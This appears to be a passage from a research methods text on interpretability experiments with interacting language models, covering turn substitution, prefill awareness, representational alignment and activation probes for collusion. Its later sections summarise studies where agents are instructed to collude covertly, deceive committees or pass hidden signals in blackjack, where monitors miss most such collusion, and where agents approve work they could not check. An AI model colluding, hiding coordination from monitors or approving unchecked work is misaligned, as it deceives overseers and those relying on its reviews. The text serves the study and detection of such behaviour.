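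For the pipes problem, the researcher would ask people to argue that the answer is 4.5 hours and collect arguments for the same answer from the peer model. Each text appears under both labels, so differences between the texts cancel out of L. The comparison between actual authors still includes every difference in length, style and quality. The actual author can affect the focal model only through such differences, because the activations depend on the tokens and not on who produced them.

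### Checking that the label registered

If a label has no effect, the focal model may have ignored it. Festor and colleagues asked participants at the end what the instructions had been and excluded 288 of the original 931 for answering incorrectly. This left unequal groups of 268 people for the AI label, 218 for the human label and 155 for no label. Excluding people after they have seen the label can bias the comparison, because the people who remember it may differ between groups. Researchers working with models can avoid this by using separate questions to choose the label wording before the main experiment.

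The simplest check is to ask the model, in a copy of the conversation, "Who wrote the quoted answer?" But the model can answer correctly by repeating the label from the prompt, so a correct answer doesn't show that the label affected anything else.

A better check measures how much the label changes the model's judgment of authorship. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in a study were by an AI. An ideal judge's log odds of "AI" would be log 16, or about 2.77, higher when told 80% than when told 20%. The increase was smaller for the base models and larger for most post-trained models. The researcher can compare the log odds of "AI" under her two labels in the same way. If they barely differ, an unchanged uncertainty score is little evidence about authorship. This check is especially important for labels that contain "not", because several of Laubrock's base models judged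 negated statements poorly.

She should also include a label known to have an effect, such as a strong or poor track record, which changed the answers of all three models that Batra and colleagues tested. If the uncertainty score does not change even with that label, it is probably too insensitive to detect the difference between a human and an AI author.

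## Does it matter who really wrote the focal model's turns?

Who wrote the focal model's turns can matter, depending on what the researcher measures. A factuality score for Gemma 3 27B reversed over a conversation about consciousness both when Gemma wrote its own turns and when another model wrote them. But Llama-3.1-70B predicted the next token less confidently when its turns contained another model's text. Swapping a model's turns also changed how its activations represented surprise and uncertainty.

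Who wrote a turn affects the focal model's activations only through the turn's wording, because the activations depend only on the tokens. Another model's reply usually contains tokens that the focal model was unlikely to generate.

Researchers often fill the focal model's turns with text it didn't write, for instance because they only have transcripts from a different model. In the pipes example, the focal model's own reply might be "The rates add up, so it takes 2 hours." Another model might write, "Great question! Let's break this down. The answer is 2 hours." If the researcher uses the focal model's own replies in the live run but the other model's in the no-peer baseline, the unfamiliar wording might raise the baseline score from 0.2 to 0.4. The peer's apparent effect would then shrink from 0.7 to 0.5, although the peer did nothing differently.

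### Replaying a script onto Gemma

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tracked how Gemma's activations separated factual from non-factual answers. They added a yes/no question and one of its two answers to the end of a conversation, then recorded the activations at the answer token. They fitted a logistic regression on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, and used it to give each answer a factuality score φ. Some training questions followed an instruction to answer everything with the opposite, so that the score would depend less on which answer the prompt called for.

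The researchers summarized the scores as a factuality margin:

M = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the other answer. Take "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about subjective experience, and count "No" as factual. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 1, it subtracts 2. A negative margin means that, overall, the regression rates the non-factual answers as more factual.

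The researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was a published conversation with another model about that model's consciousness. The other was a role play about chakras in which the assistant ended up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. The accuracy of Gemma's answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

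To test whether authorship mattered, the researchers then held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. They reused the original user's messages, changing them only where Gemma's replies required it. The margin reversed again. Lampinen and colleagues call the two results qualitatively similar, but they compared only one conversation and gave no estimate of the difference, so the reversal may have been stronger in one version.

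This comparison varies who wrote the assistant turns and does not test a peer's responsiveness. The user's side followed nearly the same script both times, with small edits only to keep the conversation coherent.

The content of the assistant turns mattered much more. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was taking. When the assistant turn was a science-fiction story the user had requested, the margin changed far less than in the role plays. A substitute for the focal model's reply about the pipes should therefore defend the same answer in the same manner. Model size also matters, since the changes were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4B version.

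### More uncertainty after another model's text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of a model's predictions:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of token x coming next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0, and one that gives two tokens equal probability has an entropy of about 0.69. A change in entropy means that the model's last-layer activation has changed too.

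Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?" Llama-3.1-70B then processed all the answers in an assistant turn, in a user turn and without a chat template. Its entropy was lowest for its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant turn. Llama's answers might have been easier for any model to predict, so the researchers had each of the five models process every set of answers in the assistant turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own text.

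The gap depended on the model's size and training. It was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama, which had no chat training, showed almost no gap. For OLMo-3-32B, G. and Lindsey could test successive stages of training:

| Training stage | Entropy on the model's own text, compared with other models' text |
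|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| After training on example replies | Lower in the assistant turn, higher elsewhere |
| After training on preferred and rejected replies | Lower in all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower in all three formats, by a wider margin |

A pilot study on a small or base model could therefore miss an authorship effect that appears in the model the researcher wants to study.

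Text that a model wrote itself can also raise the model's entropy if it comes from a different context. When asked to "describe haggis", Llama might begin its reply with "Haggis is". The researchers placed this opening after the prompt "Think of a food" and let Llama continue. Its entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than with the original prompt in all eight topics they tried. Similarly, a system prompt asking for a pirate or a scientist raised entropy on replies that the same model had written under a different persona. A reply from another run is therefore not necessarily a neutral substitute, even if the focal model wrote it.

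### Swapping only the assistant turns

G. and Lindsey also examined how activations inside the model represent surprise and entropy. The surprise of a token is

S = −log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The researchers sorted activations by surprise or entropy and averaged those with similar values. At layer 21 of 80, the averages formed curves running from low to high values.

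One comparison used the same model and chat format throughout and changed only the assistant turns in multi-round conversations, which were either the model's own or written by Qwen-2.5-3B. The curves for the two versions lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so they ran along almost unrelated directions. The paper gives no separate number for this control, but it reports that the result was close to that of a comparison between a base model on web text and a chat model on its own replies, where the average cosine similarity was near zero. Qwen-2.5-3B was also much smaller than the focal model, so its turns may have differed in quality as well as style.

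This matters for any probe the researcher fits. If rising uncertainty moves an activation by a distance d, at an angle θ to the probe's direction, the probe's score changes by d cos θ. When d is 5, the score rises by 4.5 if the cosine is 0.9, but by only 0.25 if the cosine is 0.05. An uncertainty probe fitted on other models' text could therefore miss a large change in a live run.

It is safer to fit the probe on text that the focal model wrote. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) offers minor support. It describes a model trained to interpret another model's activations. The interpreting model's chance-adjusted score rose from 0.244 to 0.274 when its training text changed from web pages to the studied model's own reasoning. The two kinds of text also differ in subject and style, so authorship may not explain the whole gain.

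A model can also represent a quantity without using it. To test whether Llama uses its representations of entropy and surprise, G. and Lindsey steered its activations toward different points on the curves. Moving them across a range of 0.93 nats on the entropy curve changed the entropy of the output by only 0.04 nats in chats. Moving them toward higher surprise on the surprise curve raised the entropy of the output by roughly as much as the range covered. The two tests used different layers and steering strengths, so the sizes of the effects are not strictly comparable, but only the surprise representation had a substantial effect.

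The surprise result suggests how substituted turns could raise the uncertainty score in the pipes example. Another model's wording contains more surprising tokens, which could strengthen the focal model's representation of surprise and make its next predictions less certain. Part of the rise in uncertainty after a substituted turn would then be a reaction to unfamiliar phrasing.

### Why the two findings can both hold

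As with a role swap, a score barely changes if the activations shift nearly at right angles to the direction used to compute it. Replaying the conversation with another model's turns can therefore reproduce the factuality result while changing how the focal model represents surprise and entropy.

The studies also measured activations at different positions, Lampinen and colleagues at the answer to a question that followed the conversation, and G. and Lindsey at tokens within the conversation. The effect of unfamiliar wording might fade by the final question. This is only a possibility, because neither study measured both quantities in the same conversation and the two studies used different models.

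Uncertainty is closer to entropy than to factuality, so the researcher in the pipes example has good reason to test for an authorship effect. She can keep the peer's messages fixed, replace only the focal model's turns with text it didn't write, and compare the uncertainty score at the same final question. If the score changes more than it does when she substitutes the focal model's own paraphrases, she should not mix turns the model wrote with turns it didn't in her main comparison.

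### When the model detects inserted text

A model may also identify text in its own turns as inserted, an ability called prefill awareness. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with questions such as "Tea or coffee?" For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one option into the model's reasoning, the opening of its reply or a complete earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had written all of its previous text.

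When the inserted text opposed its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected about a third of the insertions placed in its reasoning or at the start of its reply, but only 9% of inserted earlier turns. It never mistook its own untouched text for an insertion. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on inserted and untouched text, was therefore 55% to 68%, where 50% is chance. Four of the eight models, including the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, almost never reported an insertion.

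In this test, each model had written its own inserted text after being told to argue for a particular option. When another model rephrased the same arguments, the odds of detection rose 4.7-fold for Opus 4.5 and 22.7-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Gemini 3 Flash. When Wang and colleagues added five of Opus 4.5's normal replies to the writing instructions so that the text would imitate its ordinary style, its detection rate fell to 6% for reasoning and zero for the other two types.

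The researchers also asked models about whole transcripts that either the same model or another had produced. The table shows balanced accuracy for one wording of the question.

| Model | Coding tasks | Chats | Other agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 51.8% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
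| GPT-4o mini | 52.0% | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 49.5% | 52.6% |

These figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. Explaining how text can be inserted raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on coding tasks from 54.3% to 86.3%. Not mentioning insertion lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on chats from 74.0% to 53.5%. Formatting can also reveal the source. The evaluation software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the messages. The saved token IDs would show such tags even when the transcript on screen does not.

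None of these models has public weights, but a further test of 14 models included some whose activations outside researchers can record. The models rated how likely it was that one assistant turn in a conversation had been replaced. A model's score is the probability that it rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one, and chance is 0.5. Opus 4.6 scored 0.80, while Mistral Small 24B scored 0.60, Llama-3.1-70B 0.58 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.51. The original turns came from existing datasets, so the models had to find a turn that did not match the rest, not recognize their own writing.

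Models rarely mention insertions unless someone asks. When Wang and colleagues only told the 14 models to continue, fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering. But an insertion can affect a model that doesn't mention it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open-weight models answer factual questions and replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word such as "canoe". Over the eight tokens after each replacement, average surprise was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an untouched answer, and entropy rose in every model. Yet fewer than 0.1% of the replies said that someone had substituted a word. The experiment shows that a disturbance can go unreported, but it doesn't show how large the disturbance would be in a normal replay, because a random noun is far stranger than another model's phrasing.

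Asking the focal model is not a reliable check either. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) found that ten open-weight models claimed, on average, to have intended 25.3% of replies with inserted openings, and that their responses changed when the question asked about tampering instead. G. and Lindsey also found that Llama's explicit reports relied on a different mechanism from its entropy. They could reverse these reports by changing what Llama had stored about the user's question, but the part of this change along the surprise and entropy directions did not affect them.

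Detection of inserted turns would spoil a replay if it happened more often in one condition than in another. If the live run contains the focal model's own turns and the baseline contains inserted ones, a difference in activations may come from detecting the insertion. Using the same inserted turns in both conditions largely avoids this. Even then, detection would be a problem if it changed the property under study, for example if the focal model rejected "2 hours" as its own and became less certain of it.

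The model can also abandon an inserted position without reporting that the text was inserted. Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of trials in which the earlier turn opposed its usual preference. These reversals depended mainly on whether the text contradicted that preference, and writing the text in another model's style made little difference. Researchers can make reversals less likely by using substitute turns that give the focal model's own answer and reasons.

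### Choosing between recorded, fresh and substituted turns

The focal model's recorded turns are the best choice if the altered message comes after the last of them. Every token before that message then stays the same, and each of the model's turns is still a reply to the message that prompted it. This is the case for most role swaps and author-label swaps, and for a replay that branches at the peer's last message.

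Recorded turns cause a problem if the researcher changes something that comes before them. Suppose she changes the stated author of the peer's second message from "another AI" to "a teacher" and keeps all the replies from the live run. The focal model wrote those replies to another AI, so their tokens may be more surprising in the changed version than in the original, much like the haggis opening after a different prompt. She can check by computing the surprise of the same replies in both versions.

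If it differs clearly, she can make a second live run with the "teacher" label and use the replies from each run under both labels. Averaging over the two sets of replies then gives the effect of the label without favoring either set.

The researcher needs the focal model to write fresh turns if she wants to include effects that work through its own replies. For example, the model might become less certain only after it has written a concession. Its replies will then differ between conditions, so she needs many runs. In a frozen-peer replay, the peer's recorded messages may also no longer make sense as responses to the new replies.

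| Purpose | Focal model's turns | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the immediate effect of changing one message | Recorded | Change a message that comes after the last recorded turn |
| Measure the effect of a change over several rounds | Fresh | Average over many runs |
| Test whether authorship matters | Recorded in one condition, substituted in the other | Keep the peer's messages, the answer and the reasons the same |
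| Use a conversation that the focal model never had | Substituted | Use the same substitutes in every condition |

### Matching substitutes for surprise

Careful selection can make substituted turns less unusual for the focal model. G. and Lindsey define two quantities that can guide this selection: the surprise S of each token and its excess surprise, S − H, where H is the entropy of the prediction just before the token.

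Suppose the focal model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 1.04 nats. The most probable token has a surprise of 0.69, which is 0.35 below the entropy, and each of the others has a surprise of 1.39, which is 0.35 above it. Surprise minus entropy averages zero if the model draws tokens with exactly these probabilities, but the average is negative if it always chooses the most probable token. A substitute turn should therefore match the recorded turn's average, which need not be zero.

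No published study appears to have tested a matching procedure for this purpose, but the researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Feed the recorded conversation to the focal model and compute the average surprise and average excess surprise of each of its turns.
2. Have another model write perhaps 20 candidates for the first turn, with the same answer, reasons and approximate length. Including a few of the focal model's ordinary replies as examples should bring the style closer.
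3. Put each candidate in the conversation and compute the same two averages. Also compute the average surprise of its last few tokens, which come just before the peer's next message.
4. Keep the candidate that comes closest on all three measures, then move on to the next turn. The order matters because the surprise of a later turn depends on the earlier ones.
5. Report the differences that remain, along with the largest surprise of any single token.

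The last step is necessary because an average can hide a single surprising token. A 20-token reply averages 0.5 nats if every token has a surprise of 0.5, but also if one token has a surprise of 10 and the rest have none. The turns being compared also have to come at the same place in the conversation. Cetoli compared the tokens after each replacement with the average of a whole untouched answer, so part of the measured rise could reflect their position in the answer.

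Matching makes the substitutes more like the focal model's own writing, so they no longer represent the other model's typical style. To separate the effect of authorship from that of surprise, the researcher can also vary the two independently. She would collect predictable and less predictable replies from each model, all defending the answer of 2 hours, and choose them so that both models' replies have the same average surprise at each level. If the uncertainty score rises with surprise but barely differs between authors, unfamiliar wording is the likely cause. Any remaining difference between authors must come from another feature of the text, such as tone or sentence structure.

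## Do two models' activations align because the models interacted?

Similar activations are weak evidence that two models influenced each other, because models that read similar text have similar activations even if they never interact. To show that an interaction caused the alignment, a researcher has to compare real partners with models that did the same task in separate conversations. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for wording instead of activations, and found that GPT-5 agents shared no more wording with their own partners than with agents from other pairs. Probes for collusion raise a related problem, because colluding agents usually have a secret instruction as well as a conversation, and either could affect their activations.

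Suppose the researcher now records both models as they discuss the pipes, and their activations become more similar over six rounds. The two prompts share only the question in the first round, but by the sixth they also share almost all the messages. The similarity may have risen only because shared text now makes up most of each prompt.

### Comparing activations across models

The researcher cannot subtract one model's activations from another's unless the two models are copies. Different models may have different numbers of components, and the seventh component in one has no relation to the seventh in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by measuring the distances between activations for different texts within each model, then comparing the two sets of distances.

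Take three sentences: "The rates add up" (1), "The flows combine" (2) and "The pipe is blue" (3). Two models might place them at these distances:

| Pair of sentences | Distance in model A | Distance in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The first two sentences are the closest pair in both models, but the furthest pair differs. RSA ranks the distances within each model and correlates the ranks. Here the ranks are 1, 2, 3 for model A and 1, 3, 2 for model B, which gives a correlation of 0.5, whereas identical rankings would give 1.

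In general, let aᵢ be model A's activation for text i. The distance between two texts is

D_A(i, j) = 1 − r(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where r is the ordinary correlation between the components of the two activations. Then

RSA(A, B) = ρ(D_A, D_B)

where ρ is the rank correlation over all pairs of different texts. Three sentences are far too few for a real study. With 750 sentences, the correlation covers 280,875 pairs.

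### How much similarity needs no interaction?

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) used RSA to compare 16 models, including versions of GPT-2 and newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each sentence, they averaged each model's next-to-last-layer activations over the tokens. None of the models exchanged messages. In one experiment, one model in each pair read 750 intact sentences while the other read either the same sentences or altered versions of them.

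| What the second model read | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| The same sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases with the same meaning | 0.44 |
| The same words in scrambled order | 0.22 |
| The main words only, in shuffled order | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing hardly reduced the similarity. Two models discussing a problem often restate each other's points, so they could reach a similar score even if neither affected the other. Scrambling the words cut the similarity by more than half, so shared vocabulary explains only part of it.

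Two models' activations can be somewhat similar even when the text they read has no meaning. In another experiment, both models read the same lists of invented words, and the similarity was still 0.31. The models may have been responding to features such as length or spelling.

A researcher needs a baseline from her own models on her own task. She cannot subtract 0.47 from her result, because the score depends on the models, the layer and the texts. Wu and Khosla warn that their values may not be comparable even between their own experiments.

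The choice of texts also determines what the score can detect. On ordinary web text, Wu and Khosla found a similarity of about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 when they compared only the closest neighbors. Two models may both represent a sentence about plumbing as different from one about football, but they match much less in which of several plumbing sentences they represent as most alike. An exchange about pipes would probably change these fine distinctions, so the researcher should use test sentences that make different claims about the pipes. Sentences on unrelated topics would produce a high score that an interaction could barely change.

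RSA can also miss changes in meaning. When one model read a negated sentence and the other read the positive version, similarity fell from 0.43 to 0.18. But it hardly changed when the sentences differed in who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president". An RSA score might therefore be almost the same whether the focal model had persuaded the peer or the reverse.

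### Pseudo-pairs in a naming game

Wang and colleagues studied a game with tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names. One player sees 20 pieces and describes the highlighted one, and the other player has to pick it out. After a correct guess, the players swap roles and move to another piece. Human partners tend to settle on short labels, so a long description of an orange dinosaur becomes "the dinosaur". Such a label is a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular people about what to call something.

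Overlapping words do not prove that a pair has formed a pact, because anyone who looks at the same piece might call it a dinosaur. Wang and colleagues therefore built pseudo-pairs, which combine rounds from two real pairs that never met. Both players had described the shape before, but not to each other. The matching followed these rules:

- **Target:** Both rounds had to concern the same piece for agents, or the same outline for humans.
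- **Stage:** The rounds had to come at about the same point in their games, never more than two rounds apart.
- **Length and outcome:** The algorithm looked for rounds with the same number of turns and the same success, but relaxed these rules when it found no match.

The human games came from an existing collection, and the researchers adapted the task for GPT-5 by adding a two-letter tag to each piece.

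| | GPT-5 agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 45 | 42 |
| Rounds played by real pairs | 905 | 3,288 |
| Pseudo-pairs | 20 | 21 |
| Rounds in pseudo-pairs | 238 | 204 |
| Average words per turn in real pairs | 57 | 7 |
| Word overlap in real pairs compared with pseudo-pairs | No detectable difference | Higher, with a gap that grew over time |

The agents' overlap was close to its maximum in both real and pseudo-pairs, probably because GPT-5 describes a given piece in much the same way whoever its partner is. Without the pseudo-pairs, the overlap would have looked like strong evidence that partners adapted to each other. The agents also wrote long descriptions from the first round on, while the humans shortened theirs.

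Length differences between real and pseudo-pairs probably don't explain these results. The agents' pseudo-pairs had 14.7% fewer turns per round than their real pairs, and the humans' pseudo-pairs had 15.0% more. If longer rounds contain more shared words, these differences would have created a gap between real and pseudo-pairs for the agents and narrowed it for the humans, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found.

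The agents' result does not prove that partners had no effect. The overlap was already near its maximum, so a partner could hardly have raised it further. Both players were also the same model, and every pair saw images from one human session, so their descriptions had more reasons to agree than those of two people. Wang and colleagues describe the method as a diagnostic check, not a causal test.

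### The same test on activations

The tangram study measures words, and outside researchers cannot record GPT-5's activations. The researcher could run an equivalent test on open-weight models as follows:

1. Record many conversations between the focal model and the peer, with several on each question.
2. At the end of each conversation, add one test sentence to a copy of each model's prompt and read the activation at its last token. Repeat this for perhaps 100 sentences, always starting from the saved conversation.
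3. Compute the distances between these activations separately for each model in each conversation.
4. Calculate RSA for the real partners and for pseudo-pairs on the same question, matched for round and length.

If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the focal model and the peer in conversation i, the partner-specific part of the alignment is

G = mean RSA(Aᵢ, Bᵢ) − mean RSA(Aᵢ, Bⱼ)

where j is a matched conversation other than i. If real partners score 0.60 and pseudo-pairs 0.58, almost all of the similarity comes from the models, the task and the kind of conversation, and only 0.02 depends on the particular partner.

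Whether to match the pairs on their final answers is less clear. Models that have interacted may agree more often, and two models that both answer "2 hours" may have similar activations for that reason alone. But if the conversation produced the agreement, matching on final answers removes part of the conversation's effect. Reporting G with and without this matching would show how much of the alignment is associated with agreement.

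A positive G still doesn't show that the models adapted to each other, because real partners have read the same transcript and pseudo-pairs have not. As a control, the researcher can have both models read a recorded conversation between two other models, arranged in the same roles. The models then share a transcript, but neither has influenced the other. If they align as closely as real partners do, the shared text is enough to explain the alignment. If real partners align more closely, the reason could be mutual adaptation or that each model wrote its own turns. To tell which, the researcher would have to vary authorship separately.

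### What collusion probes detect

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents NARCBench, a benchmark that tests whether a monitor can detect from interacting agents' activations that some of them are secretly working together. The main set contains 50 scenarios in which four copies of a model form a committee and choose between two options. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver.

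In the collusion runs, two of the four agents receive a secret instruction to push for the worse option and can first talk to each other in a private channel. All four then discuss publicly for three rounds and vote. In the control runs, all four agents are honest and there is no private channel. The researchers kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed signs of coordination.

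Rose and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish colluders from honest agents within the collusion runs, using activations from the last token of each agent's public messages. All four agents had access to the same public discussion, so the probe could not identify the colluders from that discussion alone. This removes much of the shared-input problem, but the agents' private instructions still differ.

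The probe gives each agent a score, and the researchers tried several ways of combining the four scores into one for the group. One method takes the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the higher two. A separate method, activation alignment, averages the cosine similarity between the agents' activations over all six pairs, without using the probe. The activations can be compared this way because the agents are copies of one model.

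The researchers then tested the methods on two sets of scenarios they had not used for fitting. One set consisted of six kinds of office task, including code review and stock analysis. The other was a blackjack game in which one colluder covertly passed information to another. The table shows the AUROC, which is the probability that a random collusion run scores higher than a random control run (chance is 0.5).

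| Model | Office tasks, best method | Office tasks, activation alignment | Blackjack, best method | Blackjack, activation alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The best method differed between tests, so choosing it afterwards makes these results look better than could be expected from a monitor in use. The gpt-oss figure for office tasks also covers only three of the six kinds of task, because the model refused or failed to collude in the others. Even for Llama, the best method caught only 38% of collusion runs in the office tasks when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of control runs.

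High similarity between activations is not a general sign that agents are working together. In the alignment columns, similarity separated the groups almost perfectly in blackjack for three of the four models, but it was no better than chance for Qwen in the office tasks. Qwen's results ranged from 0.28 to 0.71 across the six kinds of task, with at most six collusion runs in each. Values on both sides of 0.5 suggest that collusion made the agents' activations more alike in some tasks and less alike in others.

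An early version of the paper also reported a finding about individual tokens. The current version doesn't include it, so these results should not be cited as evidence that a colluder's activations change at particular words in its partner's message.

### Collusion without an instruction

Rose and colleagues also tested agents that nobody had told to collude. In a setting that other researchers had designed, two copies of Qwen3-32B checked each other's work, but a bug cut their messages short and prevented proper checking. They approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, which the researchers counted as collusion.

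The methods transferred much less well to this setting. Three of the five scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which is chance level. Activation alignment scored 0.64. The best result, 0.73, came from a classifier that used all the agents' activations together instead of only their probe scores.

One explanation is that the probe mainly detects a secret instruction, which these agents didn't have. Another is that the agents were not really colluding. Only 2 of the 229 rounds contained any stated reasoning about collusion, and Rose and colleagues say the agents may have just shown poor judgment. A further test on a simulated message board gave scores from 0.55 to 0.74, but only four agents in it behaved collusively, too few to support a firm conclusion.

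### Did the instruction or the exchange cause the difference?

In the committee scenarios, the colluders' system prompt still contains their secret instruction when the researchers read the activations. The instruction can therefore affect the activations directly, even though all four agents receive the same user message in the final round.

The paper's example of a final-round prompt includes a colluder's instruction and the public discussion, but not the private messages. With a prompt like this, the private messages could affect the activations only indirectly, through the agents' later public messages.

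To keep the probe from relying on superficial differences, Rose and colleagues varied the names, topics and style of the instructions, and made some honest agents forceful so that the probe would not mistake forcefulness for collusion. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents. It could not, which makes a general fault in the data less likely. But no honest agent has a secret instruction, so this test cannot show whether the main probe depends on one.

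The all-honest control runs have the same limitation, because they differ from the collusion runs in the instruction, the private channel and the arguments in the public discussion. The probe's success on new scenarios doesn't show which of these differences it detects either, because colluders in the office tasks and the blackjack game were also told to deceive the others. The probe could have learned to recognize such instructions in general.

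The blackjack results fit this explanation well. The colluders tried to make their public remarks sound ordinary, and a Qwen3-32B monitor that read the remarks flagged only 1 of 20 collusion games. The activations still separated the games almost perfectly, which would be unsurprising if they reflected the instruction. However, after seeing examples of the same kind of collusion, Claude Sonnet 5 identified all 20 games with no false alarms, so the remarks did contain some evidence.

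The paper's strict definition of collusion requires that removing some communication would have stopped the harmful action. Rose and colleagues dropped this requirement for their experiments because checking it means rerunning the conversation without that communication. They note that such reruns are possible in the committee scenarios and plan to do them.

### Crossing the instruction with the partner's messages

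The researcher can separate the two causes by varying them independently. In a committee scenario, she gives the focal model either the secret instruction or an honest one, then inserts a partner's public messages from either an honest or a colluding run. She reads the probe score at the same final question in every condition, before the model writes anything. The original probe used activations from the end of an agent's own message, so she would have to refit and test it at this new position.

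Let s(i, p) be the score, where i is 1 with the secret instruction and 0 without it, and p is 1 for messages from a colluding partner and 0 for messages from an honest one. The extra effect of the colluding messages on a model that has the instruction is

X = [s(1, 1) − s(1, 0)] − [s(0, 1) − s(0, 0)]

Suppose the scores without the instruction are 0.1 with honest messages and 0.2 with colluding ones, and the scores with the instruction are 0.8 and 0.9. The instruction then raises the score by 0.7 whichever messages the model reads, and the colluding messages raise it by 0.1 with or without the instruction, so X is zero. If the scores with the instruction were 0.3 and 0.9 instead, X would be 0.5, because the colluding messages would raise the score by 0.6 with the instruction but only 0.1 without it.

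| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The instruction raises the score whichever messages the model reads | The probe mainly detects the private instruction |
| Colluding messages raise the score even without the instruction | The probe responds to what the messages say, such as which option they favor |
| Colluding messages raise the score mainly when the model has the instruction | The instruction changes how the model processes the partner's messages |
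| Neither makes a difference | The difference in the live runs came from something this test leaves out, such as the colluder's own statements |

The third result comes closest to an effect of the exchange, but it could also occur if a model told to promote the worse option reacts to anyone who supports that option. The researcher should add messages from an honest agent who prefers it. She can also swap the author labels of the accomplice and an honest colleague. If only the accomplice's name raises the score, the model is distinguishing its partner from other supporters.

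Unlike a comparison between a live run and a frozen-peer replay, this experiment doesn't test responsiveness. It also leaves out the private channel, because adding a colluder's private messages to an honest agent's prompt would amount to inviting it to collude, and the instruction would no longer be absent.

The researcher would also need pseudo-pairs to test for alignment between the two colluders, because both are instructed to promote the same option, and this alone could make their activations similar. She could run each scenario several times and compare colluders from the same run with colluders from different runs. Both kinds of pair have the same instructions, but only colluders from the same run have talked to each other. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) proposes a method for finding coalitions from agents' internal representations. The same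 comparison would be useful for such methods, since agents with the same goal may look like a coalition even if they have never communicated.

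## How should the conditions be combined and the differences measured?

One study can run the same problems under four conditions: no peer, a recorded peer labeled as a human, the same recorded messages labeled as a model's, and a live peer labeled as a model. Subtracting each condition's score from the next one's gives three differences. Each difference measures the effect of one cause only if nothing else changed between the two conditions and that effect doesn't depend on how the other causes are set. Checking the second requirement takes at least one more condition, a live peer labeled as a human.

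### Recording the conversations

The live runs come first because the frozen conditions reuse their messages. Suppose the researcher records 100 conversations, each on a different problem similar to the pipe problem, and tells the focal model that its partner is another AI model. She saves the token IDs of every call so she can restart from any round.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) organized its recordings in this way for a social-deduction game, in which players talk and vote to work out who is on which side. The researchers ran 30 games once, saving a checkpoint at the start of each game day, then resumed each checkpoint with one speaker's remarks rewritten. Because their model could answer the same prompt differently each time, they also resumed every checkpoint with nothing rewritten, as a control for comparison. All versions reused the stored model calls up to the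 first rewritten remark, so they could differ by chance only after that point.

The researcher should likewise run each live conversation twice from the same starting tokens. The difference between the two runs shows how much the score varies when the models happen to choose different words. The noise floor doesn't include this variation, because it covers only rounding on identical tokens. Using the same random numbers in paired runs, as Wu and Xiao did with their agents, reduces the variation at first. With language models, the benefit fades once the texts differ, because the same random number then selects from different probabilities.

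### Four conditions, three steps

The focal model writes fresh replies in all four conditions, so no condition contains substituted turns. Every conversation ends with the same question. The researcher projects the activation at the question's last token onto the uncertainty direction and averages the result over the 100 conversations. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the noise floor of 0.05.

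| Condition | Mean projection | Step from the condition above |
|---|---|---|
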